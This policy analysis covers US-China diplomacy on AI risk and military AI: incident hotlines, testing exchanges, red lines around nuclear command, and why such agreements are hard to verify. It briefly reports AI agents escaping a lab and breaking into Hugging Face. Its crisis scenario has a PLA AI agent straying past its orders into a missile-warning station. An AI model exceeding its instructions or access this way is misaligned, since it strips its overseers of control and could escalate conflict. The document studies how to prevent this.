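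Neither of Xinhua's reports of the meeting mentions an agreement on military AI. Bessent's account could still be accurate, because Chinese summaries often leave out parts of a conversation and China has long said that humans should control weapons. Or he may have applied Xi's general remark about human control to armed forces. Until the governments publish a text, it is safer to treat Bessent's account as an American description of a conversation than as a commitment that either military has to follow.

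### Contacts between the two militaries

The two armed forces have their own channels of communication. Their officers have met since 1998 under an agreement on safety at sea. The defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008, and in 2014 they signed memoranda on announcing major military activities and on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. None of these arrangements was designed with AI in mind, and the rules for encounters rely heavily on crews talking to each other by radio.

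In December 2016, a Chinese navy boat picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea while the ship that had launched it was nearby, trying to recover it. The drone was unarmed and used to measure the ocean. The Pentagon demanded it back, and China returned it five days later. The drone had no crew and no one was in danger, so both sides could wait. They would have had much less time if it had been armed and heading for a ship.

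Dong spoke by video with his American counterpart, Pete Hegseth, in September 2025 and met him in Kuala Lumpur around the end of October. Hegseth said afterwards that they had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and deescalate" problems. AI was not reported as a main subject. Dong apparently did not meet the American delegation at Xiangshan a year later, although regional commanders from the two countries had met weeks before.

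The September summit's one new military promise was that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". They also agreed to keep searching for the remains of missing American servicemen in China. China's foreign ministry put these commitments in a separate paragraph after the eight outcomes and did not connect them with AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the Chinese statement gave few details. The memorandum is not publicly known to have been signed.

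Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. That would be an improvement, because military talks between the two countries have often stopped when they were most needed.

In August 2022 China cancelled talks between senior commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 the Pentagon shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Li Shangfu, who became minister the next month, refused a formal meeting in Singapore while he was under American sanctions for buying Russian weapons. The military channels reopened after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.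 In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on arms control and nuclear proliferation over American arms sales to Taiwan.

American officials argue that militaries most need to talk when relations are worst, because that is when a misunderstanding could start a war. In their view, cancelling a safety channel as punishment endangers both countries.

Chinese officials see the cancellations as a response to harm the United States has caused. They regard Taiwan as part of China and say Washington cannot arm it and still expect normal military relations. They also suspect that better safety arrangements would mainly reduce the risk to American ships and aircraft operating close to China's coast, and a government that wanted those patrols to stop would have little reason to make them safer.

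The American argument is stronger for AI accidents than for patrols. China could plausibly hope that danger would discourage an American captain from sailing nearby, but danger would not deter software that has escaped from a laboratory. If a runaway agent got into a Chinese military network, China would gain nothing by refusing to answer American calls.

### The American case for keeping the lead

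Bessent explained the administration's position on 15 September, the day before Dong's speech, at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on the international financial system. "We are solving for both innovation and safety," he said, according to Hürriyet Daily News. His answers amounted to a policy on AI competition with China.

Bessent wanted to stop other countries from getting advanced chips because the American lead depends on them. He also wanted American companies to release more open models, so that users around the world would have less reason to choose Chinese ones. He warned against "regulatory capture" by the large American laboratories, meaning rules that favour the companies already ahead, because it would stop innovation. These remarks, which showed he was wary of strict domestic rules, came a day before Dong called for stronger global oversight.

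By November Bessent was describing America's lead in AI as a safety measure, telling CNBC it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. That argument makes sense if the better American models find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use them. The lead is less convincing as a defence against accidents, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from a leading American laboratory.

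He also did not think competition would undermine cooperation. He thought the two countries could race to build better AI and still agree that a human must be involved before a major military operation.

The United States kept changing its chip restrictions while the two governments talked. In November, the best chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, and he thought China was probably many years behind. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Without such a rule, a company could rent the chips over the internet and train a model on them without importing any.

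The timing was awkward for diplomacy, but American officials see no contradiction between denying an opponent chips and discussing the remaining risks with it. If AI could help that opponent plan attacks or break into networks, they would rather do both than rely on its promises.

### The charge of copying

Bessent also told the committee that Chinese developers were using American models to improve their own, and he called this theft. In this technique, usually called distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one to produce similar answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost.

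In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Chinese officials have rejected American accusations of this kind as groundless.

It is harder to say whether distillation is theft than whether it happens. Developers commonly distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks its terms of service, and using fake accounts makes the breach look deliberate. But the copier never takes the model itself, and it isn't settled how far the law protects a model's answers. Many writers and publishers have also accused American companies of training on their work without permission, which makes the companies' complaint about distillation less sympathetic, though not necessarily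 wrong.

The dispute makes it difficult for the two countries to compare methods for testing models before release, which Bessent wants them to do as part of the new dialogue. A useful comparison would include examples of how a model failed and what its developer did about it. An American company that thinks its Chinese competitors are copying its models will hesitate to share these examples, especially if they show how to get around its safeguards. Without them, the officials could still compare general methods, but they would learn less.

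### The Chinese case against the restrictions

China objects to unfairness as well as to chip restrictions. On 16 November, the day of the new American restrictions, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an AI supply chain agreement the United States had signed with nine other countries. According to China News Service (2026), Mao replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. She did not say the agreement would affect the coming summit.

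From Beijing's point of view, the United States is asking China to be open about its AI while trying to keep China behind. The Chinese version of the September agreement says the relationship should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Chinese officials can argue that a dialogue is not reciprocal when one country decides which chips the other may buy. They made much the same complaint in Geneva in 2024, so the complaint is not a reaction to Trump or Bessent.

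It is a reasonable argument against a treaty that would freeze the two countries' positions, because China would be promising to stay behind, but it is a weaker argument against an incident channel. Either government would benefit from a warning that a dangerous program is loose, even if it had fewer chips than the other, and China agreed to the channel with the restrictions in place.

Xi asked the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major disruption to the relationship. In the Chinese accounts of Shenzhen, he did not make the AI talks conditional on chips. Given the cancellations of 2022 and 2024, Taiwan is probably a greater threat to the dialogue than chips.

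Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal as tests of the improved relations. In September the two leaders had extended their trade truce by only two months, and its future now seems to depend on their next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, so if those talks break down, the dialogue could also lose the officials who started it.

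## How would shared risk assessments and rules work between rivals?

Two rival militaries could do most of what Dong asked for without trusting each other, as long as they shared warnings and procedures and kept their code secret. Rules limiting what AI weapons may do would be much harder, because neither military could easily check whether the other was following them. Dong did not discuss any of these details, which come from researchers, including a group of Americans and Chinese who have been meeting since 2019.

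### The Brookings and Tsinghua proposals

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy run an unofficial ("track 2") dialogue on AI and national security. The week before Dong's speech, two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*.

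The proposals respond to two kinds of crisis, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report. In one, an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, the sensors, communications and staff that warn a leader of an attack and relay launch orders. The AI may have malfunctioned or exceeded its instructions, but the targeted country has only minutes to decide whether the rival government ordered the intrusion. In the other, one country's defensive AI reacts automatically to suspicious activity, and a second country interprets the reaction as an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened.

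Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines that would stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, set up a military hotline for AI incidents, and agree on a definition of "meaningful human control".

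Sisson's rule is about who gives the order, so a president who personally ordered an AI-enabled attack on China's nuclear command would not break it. Jiang had gone further in May, suggesting in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026) that the two governments explore promising not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command, whoever gave the order. Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under Biden, has proposed a similar pledge, so this isn't simply a difference between Americans and Chinese.

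Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals.

### Does trust have to come first?

The national difference is clearer in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an earlier paper by Sisson from the same dialogue, with replies by Kahl and two Tsinghua scholars, Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao. Kahl accepts that verifiable agreements on military AI may not be achievable but still wants "no-regrets" measures. Xiao thinks rebuilding basic trust is the only viable path, and blames much of the mistrust on American technology restrictions. Sun makes many practical suggestions but doubts that technical arrangements can bring stability without political trust and law.

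Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, made an argument close to Kahl's, that the talks required mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. This has mostly been true of modest measures in the past. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, months after nearly going to war over Cuba. But Sun has a point about how long such measures last, since China has repeatedly suspended military talks with the United States over Taiwan.

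Lonergan thinks the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September make more sense as confidence-building measures than as arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, which makes accidental escalation less likely. These measures don't restrict weapons, so by this standard the September agreements can be useful even if they limit nothing.

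Lonergan expects the Cold War to be only a partial guide, because the politics and technology are different. She notes, for example, that Chinese leaders judge AI risks partly by the danger to the party's rule. They might therefore consider some incidents too embarrassing to report, even where the military danger was small. CNAS (2024) found that successful confidence-building measures have been rare.

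### A common list of risks and terms

Sisson divides a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Suppose a fault in an image-recognition program makes a patrol drone mistake a fishing boat for a missile boat. The drone fires, the crew dies, and the crew's government sends its own drones to retaliate. Better testing might prevent the initiation phase. A quick explanation would help only in the response phase, when further AI systems could fail and make things worse.

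The two governments could decide which crises to work on first by multiplying the probability of each by the harm it would do, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. They could instead count the ways each type of system might cause a crisis, or start with the systems closest to use. Sun Chenghao prefers the last option, while watching for surprises. This is practical, but each military would have to say which of its systems were nearly finished, information its rival wants. The two sides could avoid this problem by considering only systems already shown in parades or exercises.

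Tsinghua CISS suggested in September that the official talks use three categories from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions and systemic risks. It considers misuse by non-state groups the most promising for early cooperation. That is probably right, because officials can discuss terrorists without revealing anything about their own weapons. But because the discussion can leave out those weapons, it could go well without making either military safer from the other.

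Even friendly experts have been slow to agree on terms. The two teams in the dialogue wrote parallel lists of AI terms, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. The lists at least show where the teams disagree. Jiang worries that both governments could promise "human control" while allowing very different amounts of autonomy.

A list based on real failures reveals much more secret information than a glossary, which reveals almost none. Sun wants militaries to log cases in which an AI system's decisions differ sharply from what they expected, such as a drone picking the wrong target. If the PLA learned that an American drone often mistook trucks under wet netting for bushes, it could use wet netting to hide its trucks. The militaries would therefore probably share types of failure ("misidentified a vehicle in bad weather") and leave out which system failed and how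 often.

### Incident notification

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body through which the United States and China would agree on definitions, exchange information, notify each other of incidents and review them afterwards. It would have military and civilian subgroups and include people from industry. They based it partly on the 1998 agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They think such dialogues survive when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both countries gain something. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that past talks without these conditions have turned into airings of grievances or been derailed by unrelated disputes.

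The official channel has a similar purpose. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. To send a useful warning, a military would have to say that a system was out of control, which networks or waters it might reach, and whether its owner could still stop it. That would mean admitting that the system existed and had failed. If the system was a secret cyber weapon, the military would also be admitting to an operation.

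Kahl wants the two militaries to give advance notice of exercises with drone swarms and afterwards share what they learned about safety. Each would reveal something, but it would choose when to do so and would not have to admit to an accident. A Global Times commentary, *借鉴网络治理经验，实现跨域风险管控* (2026), proposes notice of large AI tests and of military AI deployments. Its author heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at CICIR, a Chinese state think tank. Notice of deployments would be a lot to ask of the PLA, which publishes very little about what its units have.

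Jiang would like accidents to be investigated under procedures similar to the international ones for air crashes, which aim to prevent future crashes rather than decide who is liable. Investigating a military drone accident would require the flight data and at least part of the record of what the software did. The drone's owner might hand over the last ten minutes and withhold the rest.

### A hotline

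A hotline requires the least information, because each government chooses what to say. It might not need new equipment. Lawfare suggests that the two countries could explicitly agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines, and offers as models the US-Soviet Hotline Agreement of 1963 and Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the US-Soviet hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to investigate.

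The bigger problem, which a faster line cannot fix, is that Beijing might not answer. AsiaOne reports the doubts of Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who points to the unanswered American calls during the 2023 balloon crisis. She argues that Chinese officials do not want to communicate until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days.

A partial solution would be to let a duty officer send a few fixed messages without asking for approval, such as "we have received your warning and are investigating". Kahl's proposal for standard communication procedures could include this. The messages would tell the other government very little, but it would find silence during an attack much more frightening.

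A caller could also use AI to fake a general's voice. Kahl wants both sides to promise never to imitate each other's communications, and to agree on ways to check that a call or text is genuine.

### Exchanges on testing

Kahl's suggestion to exchange principles and documented processes for testing AI, but "not code", comes closest to Dong's request to share experience. For example, the US Navy could explain that it jams a drone's radio link in trials before letting the drone carry live weapons, without having to say how many drones failed.

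Jiang similarly would have each country review the safety of its own nuclear systems in private, then share whatever lessons it could discuss openly. He mentions kill switches and parallel systems that keep working if one part breaks.

Sharing better testing methods could give an enemy more reliable weapons, which is a good reason to withhold those used for a missile's guidance system. But both countries benefit if both have safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. In the early 1960s American officials deliberately let the Soviet Union learn about the coded locks on US nuclear weapons, hoping that it would install its own. A military could make the same distinction with AI, sharing methods that stop a system from acting without orders and withholding those that make it hit more targets.

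### Red lines around nuclear command

The scope of a promise not to use AI against nuclear command networks is hard to define, because many of the satellites and cables in these networks also carry ordinary military or civilian traffic. Jiang wants the two countries to work out how to recognise such dual-use nodes and avoid attacking them.

The simplest way would be to exchange lists of the nodes that matter most to each side's nuclear command, but the American list would also help a rival choose targets. A government could reveal only broad categories, such as ground stations for warning satellites, many of which its rival already knows about. It could also cheat by declaring many of its ordinary networks "nuclear" to protect them.

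Chinese experts do not all agree on separating nuclear from conventional systems. Sun Chenghao is sceptical. He notes that many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both purposes, and thinks trying to separate them could be counterproductive. He would rather help each side assess, during a crisis, what the other's systems are doing and why.

The two militaries have discussed this danger indirectly for years. Levite and colleagues produced a joint US-Chinese study of cyber threats to nuclear command in 2021. Its contributors included a professor at the PLA's National Defense University and a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command. According to Jiang, the two governments did not adopt its points.

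Other proposed red lines would be easier to see. Jiang would ban uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, first near Taiwan and in the South China Sea, then worldwide. Kahl wants a person to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters between the two militaries, such as when a fighter intercepts a patrol plane. The CICIR commentary proposes that humans give final approval for every lethal military action. This is much stricter than the Chinese government's position, which lets a weapon pick its own targets if a person can suspend it.

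### Thirty minutes in a crisis

Suppose Chinese and American ships are in a stand-off near Taiwan. A PLA unit has sent an AI agent to look for weak points in American military communications, with orders to avoid anything nuclear. The agent follows a maintenance connection into a ground station for satellites that detect missile launches. Nobody in the unit had realised that the station supports both conventional and nuclear defence.

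| Minute | What happens | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | American software detects an unknown program in the station. | A red line naming this kind of station might have led the PLA to keep the agent away. |
| 4 | The software disconnects the station, and American officers lose part of their missile warning. | An exchange on testing might have persuaded the Americans to install a backup first. |
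| 7 | The software also blocks the servers the agent came through. PLA officers use one of them and think an American attack has begun. | A notification from Washington could explain that the block was automatic. |
| 10 | The president hears three theories: Beijing ordered the intrusion, the agent strayed, or a third party is using Chinese tools. | Shared terms would let Washington ask whether this was an "unauthorised disruption". |
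| 12 | Washington calls Beijing, and nobody with authority answers. | A duty officer could at least confirm receipt and start a search for the agent. |
| 20 | The president sends bomber crews to their aircraft as a precaution. | A message could say that this was a precaution. |
| 30 | Chinese leaders see the bombers preparing and consider moving their own missiles. | If the PLA had found the agent by now, it could admit this and help to stop it. |

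None of these measures would prove that the intrusion was an accident, since a government planning a surprise attack would also claim it was one. The Americans would have more reason to believe an explanation they could check, such as one that included a command for shutting the agent down. If the agent stopped, they could restore their warning data within minutes. The PLA would lose a cyber tool and admit to spying, which would do it serious harm, though far less than a war would.

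The 1971 agreement covered part of this situation. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. Under such a rule, Washington would have to give notice at about minute 4, even if it did not yet know who was responsible. This would tell the intruder that it had been detected, which cyber defenders usually prefer to avoid.

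The president would also have more time than the table suggests. American missile submarines at sea could retaliate even after a surprise attack, so nobody would have to launch at minute 30 because some warning data had gone missing. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that an accident or ordinary spying would also be a much more likely cause of the missing data. Jiang makes the related argument that traditional deterrence still works as long as each country can reliably strike back. Some Chinese experts go further and argue that a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would remove much of the time pressure. China has made this promise, but the United States has not, partly because its allies rely on American nuclear protection.

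### What inspectors could check

Verification is easier for missiles than for software because a large missile needs a factory, a launcher and a crew, and governments can photograph silos from space. Anyone with access to a program can copy it in seconds.

Kahl describes two problems: armed forces and civilians may use the same AI software, and a drone with AI can look exactly like one without it. Even an inspector who could open the drone might find that a single setting determines whether it asks before firing, and its owner could change that setting soon after the inspection. To rule this out, the inspector would need deep access, which each military would refuse for the same reason it would refuse access to its nuclear command software.

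Computing hardware is the easiest thing to check because the largest models need many thousands of advanced chips, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity and give off heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposed international AI agreements. These measures include visual and infrared surveillance by satellite. One earlier source lists up to a hundred measures.

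*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such checks with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines records of nuclear material with inspections, remote cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. It cites Baker's argument that, with certain preparations, verifying AI agreements would be no harder than problems nuclear arms control has already handled. It also cites the chemical weapons treaty, under which inspectors monitor weapons ingredients. Chips could play a similar role for AI. But the atomic agency depends on governments' consent and can't enforce anything alone, and an AI agency would have the same weakness.

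Hardware checks would work much better for a limit on training very large models than for a rule about weapons. Once someone has trained a target-recognition program, it may run on a small chip inside a drone, where satellites can't detect it. Limits on hardware also go out of date, a problem that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) addresses. If developers needed half as many chips each year to train the same model, a limit of 10,000 chips would, after three years, allow a model that had needed 80,000 at the start.

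For military software, inspectors would have to rely more on paperwork. Test records could show that a system had gone through certain trials, but not that the military used the same version afterwards. A digital fingerprint could help. It is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file is altered. The PLA could give American inspectors the fingerprint of a tested program, and they could later compare it with the fingerprint of the program in a drone without reading either program. They would still need access to the drone and a way to confirm that it was reporting its real software. Every update would require a new fingerprint.

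Procedures are easier to show. Observers at an exercise could see that two officers had to approve a strike, but they could not tell whether the military would keep this rule in wartime.

Logs would be more useful after an accident, because a tamper-resistant record could show who approved a strike and how long they took. Sun Chenghao argues that human control has to be demonstrable, since people often give only formal approval. Logs could provide that evidence, but a complete set would also reveal tactics, targets and working speed. A military might open the log for one disputed incident but would be very unlikely to agree to more.

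### Missiles and ships

The usual comparison is with US-Soviet nuclear arms control, which began with things that each country could count from a distance. In 1972 the two governments relied on satellites and other intelligence to check limits on missile launchers. Inspections came later, and under New START, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each carry out 18 a year. Counting and inspection could work for data centres, but there is nothing similar to count in decision-support systems or drone software.

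The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea is a better model for much of military AI because it dealt with behaviour. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and sometimes hitting each other. In May 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at its ships. The navies met every year to discuss complaints.

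A captain could see from the bridge whether the other ship was following the rules, so nobody had to inspect its guns. The agreement did not end deliberate confrontation, and in February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. But the yearly meetings had continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped.

The same approach could work for uncrewed craft. A drone boat that came too close to a destroyer would break the rules whether a sailor or a program was steering it. CNAS sees promise in verifiable measures that build on existing sea and air safety rules, and recommends amending US-China agreements. Founders Pledge's workshop notes, *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, open with a scenario in which Chinese and American autonomous systems crowd the South China Sea during a dispute over the Philippines.

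The comparison is much weaker for cyber operations, where the victim often cannot see who is nearby or what they intend. Both Cold War navies also wanted to keep sailing near each other, whereas China would prefer American patrols to leave.

The CICIR commentary finds a more encouraging precedent in cyberspace. Twenty years ago experts predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would start a war, but cyber conflict between the great powers has stayed limited. The commentary attributes this to institutions, regular communication, red lines and steady intervention. That may give diplomacy too much credit, since governments also had their own reasons to avoid a war. Jiang says the two countries trust each other very little on cybersecurity and frequently accuse each other.

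### If the other side cheats

Critics argue that unverifiable promises help whichever side breaks them. If American officers approved every shot while PLA drones secretly fired on their own, the PLA would be faster, and outsiders would be less likely to find out than if the United States cheated. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is one precedent.

In a milder example, Xi and Barack Obama agreed in 2015 that the Chinese and American governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Security companies reported fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, though the fall had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

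This objection is strong against a secret limit on speed or autonomy, because the side that keeps to it could lose a battle. It is much weaker against measures that help a country even if its rival does nothing. For example, a military that reviews its own nuclear safeguards is less likely to start a war by accident. A drone that disarms itself when it loses contact is less likely to hit the wrong ship. But it may also fail to hit its intended target, so commanders would want to make exceptions in wartime.

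A promise not to use AI against nuclear command falls in between. If China broke it, the United States would have given up an option and received nothing. Some American planners may value that option, since the United States has long studied ways to disable missiles before launch, as Jiang notes. Others might gladly give it up, because an enemy that expects to lose control of its missiles has a reason to fire them early.

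Jiang concedes that his own proposals "fall far short" of credible and verifiable assurances, but thinks doing nothing would be worse. CNAS (2026) likewise expects that talks on military AI can at best help prevent crises and let leaders stop escalation to war. It still considers military AI the easiest subject for the two governments to make progress on, because neither wants to escalate by accident.

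An attacker could abuse even a hotline by calling to say that its AI agent had escaped and asking for an hour to find it while the attack continued. The victim should keep defending its network during the call and ask for something it can test at once, such as the agent's shutdown command.
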